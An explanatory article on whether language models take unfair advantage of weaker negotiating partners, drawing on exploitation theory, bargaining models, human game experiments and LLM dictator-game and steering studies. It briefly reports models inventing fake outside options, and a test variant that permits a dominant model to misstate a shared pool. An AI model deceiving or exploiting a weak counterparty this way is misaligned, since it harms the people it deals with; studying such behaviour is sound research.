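# Do language models exploit weaker bargaining partners?

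## Bargaining power and what it means to exploit it

Bargaining power is whatever lets one side of a negotiation get a larger share of the value an agreement creates. It can come from a veto, good alternatives, patience, information or skill. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now divide money and haggle over prices in experiments and increasingly in real transactions. A model may bargain for a client (the person or firm it represents) against a counterparty (the other side). If it does well for the client, that may be because the counterparty was weak. Whether this is exploitation depends on how the word is defined, and philosophers disagree about the definition.

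One case, close to an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), illustrates most of the vocabulary. A traveller must sell her phone today because a thief has emptied her hotel room and she needs cash to get home. A pawnbroker will pay her $100. The only private buyer she can find could get the same model from a shop for $200, and he can wait. If she had a week to advertise, she could expect about $180.

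The pawnbroker's $100 is her outside option, the best she can get without a deal with the buyer. (The negotiation term is BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".) It sets her reservation price, the worst price she would still accept. The buyer's outside option is the shop, so his reservation price is $200. Any price between $100 and $200, the zone of possible agreement, leaves both better off than no deal. The surplus is the value the sale creates beyond what both would have without it, here $100. The price divides the surplus without changing its size. At $150 each side gains $50, while at $110 he gains $90 and she gains $10.

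Without the theft, her outside option would have been the $180, and the zone would have run only from $180 to $200. So she has lost most of her bargaining power before anyone names a price. The buyer may not know this, because people rarely know each other's reservation prices. But if he hears about the theft, he learns roughly how low he can go.

### Strength, hard bargaining, deception, exploitation

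Say the phone goes for $130. The price alone does not reveal what the buyer did to get it.

He may have only made an offer, which she took because the pawnbroker's was worse. In that case, he got more because he was stronger. Or he may have opened at $105 and conceded slowly. That is hard bargaining, which needs no advantage, because equally placed dealers often do it to each other and a weak party can do it too. Or he may have falsely told her that someone else was offering him the same phone for $120. That is deception, which is objectionable whatever the final price and works on strong counterparties as well as weak ones. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, found invented outside options like this in negotiations by people as well as by models.

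To exploit someone, in the moral sense, is to take unfair advantage of them. The difficulty is in deciding what counts as unfair, since taking advantage of a weakness is sometimes acceptable. Nobody blames a chess player, for example, for attacking a weak spot in the opponent's defence.

### What makes the advantage unfair

Some philosophers judge exploitation by the price. Alan Wertheimer argued in 1996 that a fair price is what a good would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side is under undue pressure or knows more than the other. John Locke similarly held in 1661 that if anchors usually sell for £100, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for one, though a merchant may charge a whole town more for corn when it is scarce there. On this view, the traveller should get about $180.

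But a bargain is often fair even when one side is under pressure or knows less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and that this is not unfair. People may also reasonably profit from information they worked to acquire. Deciding which pressures are "undue" seems to require a separate theory of justice.

Other accounts start from the victim's position. Robert Goodin holds that exploitation violates a norm of protecting the vulnerable, however they came to be vulnerable. Mikhail Valdman, whose view *Exploitation and the Vulnerability Clause* (2014) examines, defines wrongful exploitation as extracting excessive benefits from someone who cannot reasonably refuse. Ruth Sample considers the wrong a kind of disrespect, in which the exploiter treats a person's unmet basic needs as an opportunity for profit. Nicholas Vrousalis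 defines exploitation as self-enrichment through domination, which does not require unfair terms. Richard Arneson replies that selling a sandwich to a hungry person uses her hunger for gain but wrongs nobody if the price is ordinary. That reply seems right, and it suggests that an account based on vulnerability also needs some standard for the terms. Benn's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, requires both that the victim has no reasonable alternative and that what she gets is out of proportion to what she pays.

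At $130, however, the traveller is $30 better off than she would have been with the pawnbroker. Both she and the buyer consent and gain, no third party suffers, and the buyer had every right to walk past her. According to what philosophers call the non-worseness claim, buying the phone therefore can't be worse than walking past. Most who write on exploitation doubt this claim. A common response is to compare the deal with a fair one, which would have left her better off, rather than with no deal. One could also accept the claim and conclude that walking past was less innocent than it looked.

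The debate continues. Richard, in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*, argues that defences of low wages hold up even if the non-worseness claim fails, because they also draw on Wertheimer's idea that exploitation is a mispricing in defective markets. Ferguson, in *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*, rejects the widely held view that exploitation is wrong because it is unfair.

### A working definition

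Experiments don't need a settled theory of exploitation, but they need a definition that researchers can check against data. One workable definition is using the other side's weakness to take more than a stated fairness benchmark would give. Researchers have to name the benchmark each time, because the same deal can count as exploitation under one benchmark and not under another. The traveller's $130 is $20 less than she would get from an equal split of the surplus and $50 less than the ordinary market price, but it meets a basic-needs benchmark if a bed and a ticket home cost $120.

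An equal split is the easiest benchmark to compute, but it can give badly wrong results. If a hiker lost in the desert values her life at $1 million and pays $1,000 for a bottle of water, she receives 99.9% of the surplus, so by the equal-split standard she is exploiting the seller. The benchmark also doesn't account for how reservation prices were set. In the phone case, the midpoint is $150 only because a thief pushed the seller's reservation price down to $100.

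The other half of the definition, "using the weakness", also needs evidence. A buyer who opens at $130 with every seller has not used the theft. We can check this by running the same negotiation without the weakness and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

The definition leaves out awareness. In earlier work, Ferguson proposed that an exploiter must also believe, or be negligent in not believing, that the gains wrong the other party. That is a sensible condition for blaming a person. But it is much harder to establish what a model believes than what it gained, so it seems better to treat awareness as a separate question than as part of the test.

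### Writing weakness into a test

The most direct way to weaken a counterparty is to remove its right to refuse. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the split. The prompt can be very short. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the model is told that it has a partner and that its role is "to decide how to divide $100." *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which uses sums of $5 to $15, explains the appeal of the design. Because the recipient cannot reject or punish, generosity cannot be a bargaining move, and researchers tend to read it as altruism, a fairness norm or concern for self-image.

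In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can veto it, leaving both with nothing. This threat is the responder's entire bargaining power, and an early attempt to write such games for language models shows how easily a scenario can lose it. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) wanted many varied scenarios, each based on a known game. They paid crowdworkers to write some and had text-davinci-002, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, write others. For each scenario about dividing something, the human writers supplied one passage in which the receiver could refuse and another in which the receiver was certain to accept. In a sample line for refusal, Anne destroys the cake if she rejects Sally's offer. In a sample line for certain acceptance, Bob knows that "Alice is in serious need of additional profits".

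Bargaining power was hard to write into scenarios. Crowdworkers accepted only 115 of the 400 dividing scenarios the model wrote. The most common fault, present in 48% of them, was that the proposer had no authority to split what was being divided. The researchers' spot check suggested that 28% of the accepted scenarios should also have been rejected.

Chan and colleagues also changed the ultimatum game so that a rejection cost the receiver its share but left the proposer's intact, because they found it extremely difficult to invent convincing reasons why the proposer's payoff should vanish too. Suppose the proposer offers the receiver $20 out of $100. Under the usual rules, a refusal costs the receiver $20 and the proposer $80, so the proposer has good reason to offer more. Under the changed rules, a refusal costs the proposer nothing, so the receiver can still refuse in protest but has no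 leverage. Chan and colleagues are open about this, and they used the game only to see whether models in the receiver's role would reject stingy offers. However, the instructions for scenario writers in their appendix still use the original rule, under which a rejection leaves both sides with nothing. Anyone reusing the scenarios would need to check which payoffs each one describes.

Inequality can also come from who moves last and how much that player may take. In Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four copies of one model share a common-pool resource, a stock that anyone may draw on and that collapses if too much is taken. Three subordinate agents each take up to $30 from a pool of $120. The dominant agent sees what they took before making its own choice. A "boss" has the same $30 limit, while a "king" has no limit and is told in its prompt that "you may extract everything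 remaining if you choose". Borah gives the players no names or personalities, so any effect should come from the rules. The words "king" and "peasant" are hardly neutral, though, and Borah tested the labels separately.

The traveller lacked alternatives and time, and Shah and colleagues build both factors into a house sale. Their weak buyer has small children, a wife pressing for a quick move, and no other leads ("the seller you are going to talk to is your only option"). The strong buyer is an investor considering several similar houses. The weak seller faces a recession and wants to sell "come what may", while the strong seller has plenty of interest and no need to hurry.

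The seller's reservation price is $225,000 and the buyer's is $235,000 in both the strong and weak versions of this design. In the phone case, a worse alternative changed the reservation price, but here it changes only the description of the party's situation. A model that settles at the same price in every version may therefore be ignoring leverage, or it may be treating the stated limits as the only facts that matter.

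A designer can also control what each side knows. Private reservation prices already keep each side from knowing the other's limit. In a harsher variant of Borah's game, the king sees the true size of the pool and announces a figure to the peasants. The king is told that "the announced value does not need to match the true pool value", and the peasants' prompt warns them that the figure may be false. Because the king has explicit permission to mislead, the variant tests whether a model will deceive when allowed to, not whether it would lie unprompted.

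Unequal stakes are harder to isolate. Alice's serious need of profits and the young family's need for a house are both examples, but each comes with another weakness. Chan and colleagues use Alice's need as the reason she is sure to accept, so she in effect has no veto. Shah and colleagues pair poor alternatives with high time pressure in every weak role. If a model pushes such a buyer harder, we can't tell which weakness it responded to.

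The last method creates inequality through the choice of model for each side, so the prompt doesn't need a line about it. In self-play a model bargains against a copy of itself, and in cross-play it bargains against a different model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) pairs GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini-3-Pro from Google and Qwen3-Max from Alibaba, and runs each pairing twice so that each model plays both buyer and seller. Otherwise, a model might do well because it had the more favourable role.

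### Where exploitation can show

The most obvious measure of exploitation is the final split. In a dictator game, this is the fraction given away. In a house sale, it is where the price falls within the zone of possible agreement, and in Borah's commons, it is the fraction of the remaining pool that the dominant agent takes. These numbers are easy to compare across models, but they are ambiguous because a lopsided split can come from a ruthless winner or from a loser who gave in for no reason.

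A model's stated reasoning can help to separate the two. Many models write out their thinking before they act, and a model acting as a buyer might write "she has to sell today, so she will take $105". In Borah's study, human annotators labelled 360 samples of such reasoning as prosocial or individualistic. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) analyses the language of models' open-ended answers as well as the sums they give away. Stated reasoning is the nearest thing to evidence on Ferguson's awareness condition, but it is only text that the model produced and may leave out whatever drove the choice.

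Exploitation can also appear in the messages the counterparty receives. A threat promises harm if the other side refuses, which goes beyond truthfully saying "I can buy elsewhere." Pressure on need means repeatedly bringing up the other side's weakness, as when the buyer keeps reminding the traveller that the last train leaves at six. A model can create dependence, for instance by offering a small supplier generous terms on condition that it drop its other customers, and then raising its demands. It can also deny redress by refusing a refund it owes because the customer has no cheap way to pursue it. Dependence and denied redress take time to develop, so a test that ends with a single deal will usually miss them.

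## What bargaining theory and human experiments predict when one side is weaker

Suppose two people can divide $100 if they agree on how. One has an outside option of $40, and the other has nothing to fall back on. Economists have two standard theories of what the stronger party will get, and the predictions differ by about $20.

### Splitting the gains: the Nash solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in 1950 without describing any haggling. He listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. It should leave no money on the table, and it should treat two people in identical positions identically. It shouldn't change when someone measures a party's utility (how much an outcome is worth to that party) on a different scale, or when options that nobody would have chosen disappear. Only one rule meets all these conditions, which is to choose the agreement that maximises

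(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the utilities the parties get from the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without one.

If utility is money and the stronger party gets x, the product is (x − 40) × (100 − x). An equal division gives 10 × 50 = 500 and a 60–40 division gives 20 × 40 = 800. The maximum is 30 × 30 = 900, at x = 70. So the stronger party gets $70 and the weaker one $30, and both are $30 better off than without a deal. Each extra dollar in a party's outside option adds 50 cents to its share.

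Caution also lowers a party's share. Suppose neither party has an outside option, but one of them values money at its square root, a common way to represent someone who dislikes risk. The Nash solution maximises (100 − y) × √y, where y is the cautious person's share, and gives that person $33. Poorer people often have more reason to avoid risk, so the Nash solution can give them a smaller share. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rival rule in 1975, under which each party gets the same fraction of the largest utility gain it could get. This rule gives the cautious person $38. In the $40 example, both rules give $70 and $30.

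### Haggling over time: Rubinstein's model

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model describes the process of haggling. One player proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or waits a round and makes a counter-offer, with no limit on the number of rounds. Players value money less the later they receive it. A discount factor of 0.95 means that a dollar in the next round is worth 95 cents now, and a more patient player has a higher discount factor.

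Each player offers just enough that the other has no reason to wait. Let x be the share player 1 keeps when she proposes, and y the share player 2 keeps when he proposes. If player 2 rejects her offer, he can get y one round later, which is worth δ₂y to him now (δ₂ is his discount factor). She therefore offers him exactly that, so 1 − x = δ₂y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = δ₁x. Solving the two equations gives

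x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

With discount factors of 0.95 for her and 0.80 for him, this is 0.20 / 0.24, or about 83%. Little of her advantage comes from moving first, since she would still get 79% if he made the first proposal. His impatience costs him money even though they agree immediately in the model. Two players with the same discount factor of 0.95 split the sum about 51 to 49.

Now suppose one of these two equally patient players can quit after rejecting an offer and collect $40 elsewhere. She would be giving up about $50 to get $40, so her threat to leave isn't credible and the split stays near 50–50. Under this outside-option principle, an alternative matters only if it beats what a party would get by continuing to bargain. If she could collect $60 elsewhere, the other player would have to offer her $60 but no more, whereas the Nash solution would give her $80.

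Which theory fits depends on how she would get the $40. If talks might collapse by accident in any round and leave her with $40, she has less to lose from each delay, and the split approaches 70–30. The same happens if she earns the equivalent of $40 while the dispute continues, as a striker with a second job might. But if she can get the $40 only by ending the talks for good, it just sets a minimum for her share.

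The two theories also disagree about the traveller who had to sell her phone. Suppose an unsold phone is worth nothing to her tonight. She and the buyer then have $200 to divide, and two equally patient bargainers would settle near $100, which is what the pawnbroker pays. She is less patient than the buyer, so haggling alone would get her less than $100. The pawnbroker's offer therefore sets the minimum, and the predicted price is $100. The Nash solution, with the pawnbroker's offer as her fallback, predicts $150. The $130 in the example is $30 above the first prediction and $20 below the second.

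So a lopsided split doesn't prove exploitation. An 83–17 division can come from patience alone, between two players who don't lie and know everything about each other. A deal that matches theory isn't necessarily fair either. The Nash solution treats the parties alike only after taking their outside options as given, and the traveller's outside option is low because of a thief. Rubinstein's model predicts what self-interested players would do, not what they should do.

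Bargaining theory often predicts behavior badly. Güth and Tietz ran two-round games in which the sum shrank by either nine tenths or one tenth if the first offer failed. In both versions, self-interested players would leave one side with about a tenth of the money, but this never happened, as Güth and Kocher report in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (2013). Players also rejected unfair first offers even when they could not earn as much later. In another experiment, researchers tracked which figures players looked up on a screen. Players made their early offers before checking how much money the later rounds would hold, so they can't have been reasoning backwards from the end.

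### Adding a dislike of inequality

In the ultimatum game, self-interest gives an even starker prediction. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so the proposer should offer the smallest amount possible. People don't behave this way, and in 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function that could explain why. For two players, it is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

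Here xᵢ is the player's own money and xⱼ is the other player's. α measures how much the player minds each dollar of being behind, and β how much they mind each dollar of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α.

Take a dictator who divides a sum of 1 and gives away a share s, up to half. The dictator keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s, so the utility is

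(1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = 1 − β + (2β − 1)s

Giving a dollar costs the dictator a dollar but narrows the gap by two. A dictator with β above 1/2 therefore gives until the shares are equal, while one with a lower β gives nothing. Real dictators often give something in between, which fits the formula only if β is exactly 1/2, so the formula is too simple to describe individuals.

A responder who accepts a share s below half gets utility s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting gives a utility of 0. The responder therefore rejects when

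s < α / (1 + 2α)

The threshold is 25% of the sum when α = 0.5, 33% when α = 1, and 40% when α = 2. It stays below half however much the responder minds being behind. A proposer who cares only about money but expects to meet such responders will offer a substantial share. Selfish and fair-minded proposers can therefore make the same offers, which makes ultimatum offers hard to interpret.

Researchers still disagree about why people turn down money. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) combine social preferences with moral concerns in a model where people reject positive offers if and only if they are at least somewhat spiteful. Moral concerns raise the lowest offer that a spiteful person will accept. If the model is right, a rejection is weaker evidence of the responder's principles than it seems.

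### What people give with and without a veto

*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered an average of 40% of the sum and responders rejected 16% of offers. Güth and Kocher note that the most common offer is an equal split and that responders refuse most offers below 20%. Because of these refusals, even a proposer who wants only money does best by offering 40% to 50%.

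People offer less in the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject the offer, than in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of 96 ultimatum and 144 dictator results, reports mean offers of 41.5% in the ultimatum game and 25.3% in the dictator game, or 42.6% and 30.6% after a correction for publication bias. The dictator average is very similar to the one in an earlier survey, *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011). The power to reject an offer therefore raises the recipient's share by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. But dictators still give away a quarter or more of the money on average, so fear of rejection can't fully explain ultimatum offers.

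Mean dictator giving varied widely across individual studies, from 6.3% to 47%. The meta-analysis also estimated how offers varied with economic development. At the lowest level of development in its data, people offered 42% when the recipient had a veto and 36% when the recipient did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. At the highest level, they offered 38% with a veto and 21% without one.

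The way players get their roles also affects how they split the money. When Güth and Tietz auctioned the roles, proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did. Equal splits almost disappeared, and responders got about a third of the money. Most experiments assign roles at random and give players money they didn't earn, which probably makes an equal split seem more natural than it would in a shop.

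### Weakening the veto by degrees

In *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game*, Suleiman (1996) studied games that fall between the ultimatum game, where the responder can veto the split, and the dictator game, where the responder has no veto. After a rejection, both players keep a fraction, delta, of what the proposer had assigned them. This delta is unrelated to the discount factors above. At a delta of 0, the game is the ordinary ultimatum game. At 1, a rejection changes nothing, so the proposer is in effect a dictator. At 0.9, a responder who rejects $20 out of $100 gets $18, and the proposer gets $72 instead of $80.

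If both players care only about money, delta makes no difference as long as it is below 1. The responder accepts any positive offer, so the proposer offers almost nothing. Delta does matter under Fehr and Schmidt's function. A rejection multiplies both payoffs by delta, so the responder's threshold doesn't change, but the proposer loses less from a rejection when delta is higher. Suppose α = 1, so the responder rejects anything below a third. A selfish proposer can offer a third of $100 and keep $67. If delta is 0.9, he can instead offer nothing, let the responder refuse, and keep $90. When delta is above two thirds, a selfish proposer earns more by offering nothing, so the ability to reject no longer protects the responder.

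Offers in Suleiman's experiment fell as delta rose, and players' beliefs also shifted. *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining* (van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf, 2004) gives the clearest figures. The researchers first gave students nine choices between pairs of payoffs, such as 500 points each or 560 for oneself and 300 for someone else. They labelled students "prosocial" if they mostly chose equal payoffs and "proself" if they put their own payoff, or their lead over the other person, first. Then 160 students each decided how many of 100 chips to offer a partner.

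| | Offer when a rejection destroys everything (delta 0) | Offer when a rejection destroys 10% (delta 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial students | 48.4 | 44.8 |
| Proself students | 45.8 | 31.7 |
| All students | 47.3 | 38.7 |

The two groups made similar offers to a partner with a full veto, and only the proself students made significantly lower offers to a partner with a weak one. They expected the weaker partner to be less satisfied, rating that partner's likely satisfaction at 3.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.1 for a partner with a full veto. Their lower offers meet the "using the weakness" half of the working definition of exploitation, because only the partner's ability to retaliate changed.

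Power does not seem to make people less generous in general. In *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game* (Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing, 2014), pairs of students in Zürich bargained online over how to divide 300 simple sums. If the responder refused the proposer's offer, there were 600 sums to do. When the responder was weak, a proposer could offer to do 30 sums and leave the responder 270. Refusing would have raised the proposer's load to 270, but the responder would have had to do 330, 60 more than by accepting. Proposers made the most selfish offers more often when the responder was weak than when the proposer was. But when the students could donate money to the Red Cross, the amount they gave didn't vary with the power they had held. With only 98 completed games, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

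### Is a little power worse than none?

In a modified ultimatum game, Handgraaf and colleagues (2008, *Less power or powerless?*) found that offers fell as the balance of power shifted towards the proposer, but rose again when the recipient was completely powerless. Purely strategic proposers would have kept lowering their offers as recipients lost power, and would have offered the least to those with none.

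They propose that proposers see a recipient with a weak veto as an opponent and can consider how little that opponent will accept. In their account, a recipient with no veto depends entirely on the proposer, who therefore feels responsible for them. Their analysis supports this, since feelings of social responsibility statistically accounted for the increase in offers. An earlier experiment by van Dijk and Vermunt is consistent with this explanation. Participants felt more strongly that they ought to share fairly in a dictator game than in an ultimatum game, according to the summary in *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings*.

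Recipients in the study by Handgraaf and colleagues did not expect this. They preferred more power to less and expected to do better with it, especially when the alternative was having none. So someone offered a token right of refusal will probably take it and may end up with less than they would have without it.

However, the pattern doesn't appear in averages across studies. Dictators give 25% to 31% on average, while the students in the 2004 experiment offered 39% to a partner with a weak veto, and even the proself students offered 32%. These comparisons mix different countries, instructions and stakes, so they can't refute a difference found within one experiment. But they suggest that a powerless partner makes proposers more generous only under some conditions, perhaps when the setting makes the proposer's responsibility obvious.

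An experimenter who runs only a dictator game and an ordinary ultimatum game will miss the weak vetoes in between, where some people are at their stingiest. The extreme case is Chan and colleagues' altered ultimatum game, in which the proposer loses nothing if the responder refuses. Experimenters call this an impunity game. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a review of what influences responders, reports that people are less likely to reject unfair offers in impunity games than in the ordinary game.

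### Worse information and worse alternatives

A responder with a full veto can still be weak, for example because they don't know what an offer is worth. In another experiment by van Dijk and colleagues, each chip was worth twice as much to the proposer as to the responder. To split the money equally, a proposer had to offer 67 of the 100 chips. An offer of 50 looked fair to a responder who didn't know the chips' value but gave the proposer twice as much money.

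When responders knew the values, proself students seemed about as fair as prosocial students, offering 58 chips compared with 59. When responders didn't know, proself students offered 43 chips and prosocial students 56.

*Interplay between different forms of power and meritocratic considerations shapes fairness perceptions* (Lois and Riedl, 2022) is the closest human test of unequal outside options. Pairs of people in the UK earned 100 points by counting zeros in tables of digits, then played an ultimatum game over the points. If they failed to agree, one player got 60 points and the other got 10 in the unequal version, while both got 35 in the equal version. In both versions, agreeing added 30 points to the pair's total. The Nash solution is 75–25 in the unequal version and 50–50 in the equal one, so the stronger player should gain 25 points from having the better outside option.

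People moved in that direction, but not nearly as far. Proposers with the 60-point option kept 8.5 points more than proposers in the equal version, and 5.5 more in a second experiment. Responders who had only 10 points to fall back on lowered the minimum they would accept by 12.7 and 8.0 points in the two experiments. Under the outside-option principle, the stronger player's share would rise by about 10 points, from 50 to 60, which is closer to what proposers did. But these games allowed only a single offer, so they don't really test either theory. Most participants proposed an equal or nearly equal split, whatever their options.

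Lois and Riedl also asked each player which division was fairest. Players with the better option named larger shares for themselves than players in the equal version did. Players with the worse option mostly still considered an equal split fair, even though they accepted less. The exception was responders who had been told that their option reflected their performance on an earlier task, who named smaller shares as fair. In a third experiment, a computer made the offers and set the minimum demands for the players, and the link between bargaining behaviour and views of fairness disappeared. This suggests that people partly adjust their idea of fairness to justify what they have just done, which makes a strong party's opinion of what is fair a poor benchmark.

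### Four benchmarks

Researchers can compare a model's deals with an equal split, the Nash split, the competitive price or the deals people make in the same position. The table shows each benchmark for the example at the start of this section, where the stronger side has a $40 outside option.

| Benchmark | Weaker side's share of $100 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | $50 | Ignores both sides' alternatives |
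| Nash split | $30 | Accepts the alternatives as given, however they arose |
| Competitive price | Almost nothing to $60, depending on which side has rivals | Needs a real or imagined market |
| What people do | Probably a little under $50, judging by Lois and Riedl | Varies with the rules, the country and the people |

The competitive price varies so widely because competition can outweigh every other factor. According to Güth and Kocher, when several proposers make offers to one responder, who picks the best, the responder gets almost the whole sum. When several responders compete for one proposer's offer, the proposer gets well over half. In the $40 example, rival strong parties would bid until each was left with $40, so the weaker side would get $60. Wertheimer's fair price for the traveller's phone, about $180, is also a competitive price.

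In negotiations over a price, the equal split and the Nash split are often the same. If utility is just money and the reservation prices reflect each side's outside option, both put the price at the midpoint between the reservation prices, which is $150 for the phone. They differ when the parties divide a fixed sum and one of them has a better alternative. The Nash split does not apply to a dictator game, because the game has no disagreement outcome.

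Comparing a model with people only makes sense if both played under the same rules. Giving away 30% is about average for people in a dictator game, but low for human proposers in an ultimatum game. For games with a shared resource, models need to be compared with human results from similar games, such as the experiment with "bosses" and "kings". Averages can also mislead when people fall into distinct groups. A model that always offered 39 chips to a partner with a weak veto would match the average student in the 2004 experiment, but be less generous than the typical prosocial student and more generous than the typical proself one.

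## One-shot games: dividing money with someone who cannot refuse

The dictator game is the clearest test of whether a model exploits a weaker partner, because the recipient has no bargaining power and any gift is voluntary. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes the game as a pure measure of prosociality, or concern for others' welfare.

That interpretation is less certain for a language model. The money is imaginary and the model has no use for it, so it loses nothing by being generous. But the game shows how a model divides money when the prompt leaves it free to choose, and researchers can check whether the division changes when the recipient has more power.

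### Most models split the money equally

Some early studies gave models personas to play. Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, examined how these personas affected giving. *Benevolent Dictators?* tested eight models without personas: GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. All eight are now far behind the best models.

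The standard prompt gave the model $10 to divide between itself and "a participant". Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, so the researchers wrote ten neutral versions of the prompt and ran each ten times. They then tried eight variants each of the sum, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message). Each model answered in its own words and then converted its answers into numbers.

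The models typically chose an equal split, whatever the system prompt, sum or unit. People, by comparison, give away about 28% on average. When models split unequally, they usually gave more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. Qwen was the exception, keeping the larger share more often than the others.

Other studies also find many equal splits. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, ran the game 100 times with GPT-4o, which gave away $50 of $100 every time. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, tested ten models that anyone can download and found that most favoured offers near half. But Google's Gemma 3 always gave nothing, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick usually gave very little.

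Cook and colleagues also fitted Fehr and Schmidt's utility function to the models' choices. β, the weight on being ahead, was between about 1.5 and 3.7 for every model they could fit except Maverick. Human estimates are around 0.4 to 0.5. Taken literally, a β above 1 means that a player would throw away a dollar of its own money just to reduce its lead, which seems unlikely for any model. A simpler explanation is that these models nearly always answer "half", and the formula can reproduce such regular answers only with a very large β.

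### The amount depends on irrelevant details

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" had little effect on how models shared money, except for Mixtral. Longer prompts, taken from commercial chatbots, sometimes had a large effect. DeepSeek's system prompt made the DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama models more generous, and Grok's did the same for Gemini, GPT and Llama. The paper is inconsistent about Llama, however, because it also lists it among the models that barely changed. Claude's prompt had no significant effect on any model. Companies wrote these prompts for general conversation, so a developer could change how a model shares money without meaning to.

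Claude and DeepSeek stayed close to an equal split across all the sums and units, which included litres of water and kilograms of rice. Gemini, Grok and, to some extent, Mixtral were erratic. Gemini gave away a larger share as the sum grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller one. It was also far more generous when the prompt said "BTC" than when it said "Bitcoin", even though both refer to the same currency.

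The researchers also counted two kinds of words in the answers: those that signal justification, such as "because" and "therefore", and those that signal confidence or doubt, such as "definitely" and "I think". DeepSeek used more of both, and a wider variety, when it split the money equally than when it favoured one side. Most of the models, including GPT, offered little justification, and GPT and Mixtral used relatively few markers of confidence or doubt. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek was reasoning more deeply. However, word counts measure only how much a model explained its choice, and the explanation may not have influenced the choice.

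Human studies have found that sad people share more, and *Sparks of Rationality* tested whether models do too. The researchers induced sadness either through the prompt or by adding a "sadness" signal to the model's internal activity. Both methods increased giving in models that write out their reasoning before answering. The effects were weaker and less consistent in models that answer immediately.

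When the sadness came from the prompt, the models tended to treat it as a premise ("because I feel X, I choose Y"), so they may have been working out what a sad person would do. The recipient's need had not changed, so the extra money wasn't a response to the recipient's situation.

Even the answer format can change the result. Wang and colleagues tested four models on five decisions, including dictator giving and both roles in the ultimatum game. Replacing an open answer with a list of 21 options significantly changed 11 of the 20 results. An average from one prompt is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave elsewhere.

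### Finding and changing the features behind giving

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* examines the internal workings of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each of its 32 layers, the model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers. The researchers used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express these numbers as a combination of "features", which are easier to interpret because many correspond to recognisable ideas.

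With a neutral prompt, the model gave away 46.4% of $100 on average. The researchers then changed one word of the prompt. As a "generous decision maker" the model gave 49.1%, and as a "selfish decision maker" it gave 22.1%. They compared the model's internal activity in these two cases to find features that matched the difference. To avoid relying on one wording, they repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts, which used different sums or words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They selected the 2,048 strongest features among those that appeared in every comparison and always pointed in the same direction. These made up 0.024% of all features and were concentrated in the middle layers, especially around layer 20.

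The researchers used activation patching to test whether the features cause generosity or only accompany it. They ran one prompt but replaced the activity of chosen features with values recorded under the other. Patching in "selfish" values reduced giving, and patching in "generous" values increased it. Most of the effect came from 328 features that were relatively more active on multi-step problems, such as school mathematics. Under the "generous" prompt, switching these features to their "selfish" values reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, over a third of the gap between the two prompts. Switching 327 features associated with quicker judgments, such as whether a film review is positive, reduced it by only 1.0 point, and switching a random set of the remaining features reduced it by 0.6 points.

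The researchers also grouped features by the words they made the model more likely to produce. Features linked to words like "zero" and "split" affected giving, while those linked to emotional words like "sad" and "fun" had little effect. Of the first group, 67% counted as self-interested and 33% as fair. But the list of self-interested words included "low", "small" and "all", so these percentages don't measure how selfish the model is.

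Finally, the researchers combined the differences between the generous and selfish cases into a single steering vector, **f**. They added it to the model's internal activity, **h**, while the model answered a neutral prompt:

**h′** = **h** + α**f**

Here α is the strength of the push and is unrelated to the α in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Positive values moved the model towards an equal split, and negative values towards giving nothing.

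The same vector also changed the model's choices in games that the researchers had not used to build it. In the trust game, an investor decides how much of $100 to send to another player. The money sent triples, and the other player may return some of it. The model sent 16.4% without steering, 43.2% with positive steering and 2.8% with negative steering. Positive steering also increased contributions to a shared fund and offers in the ultimatum game.

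As a responder in the ultimatum game, the model demanded more under positive steering. A push towards equal shares would explain both this and the larger gifts, whereas a vector representing pure generosity should have made the model willing to accept less.

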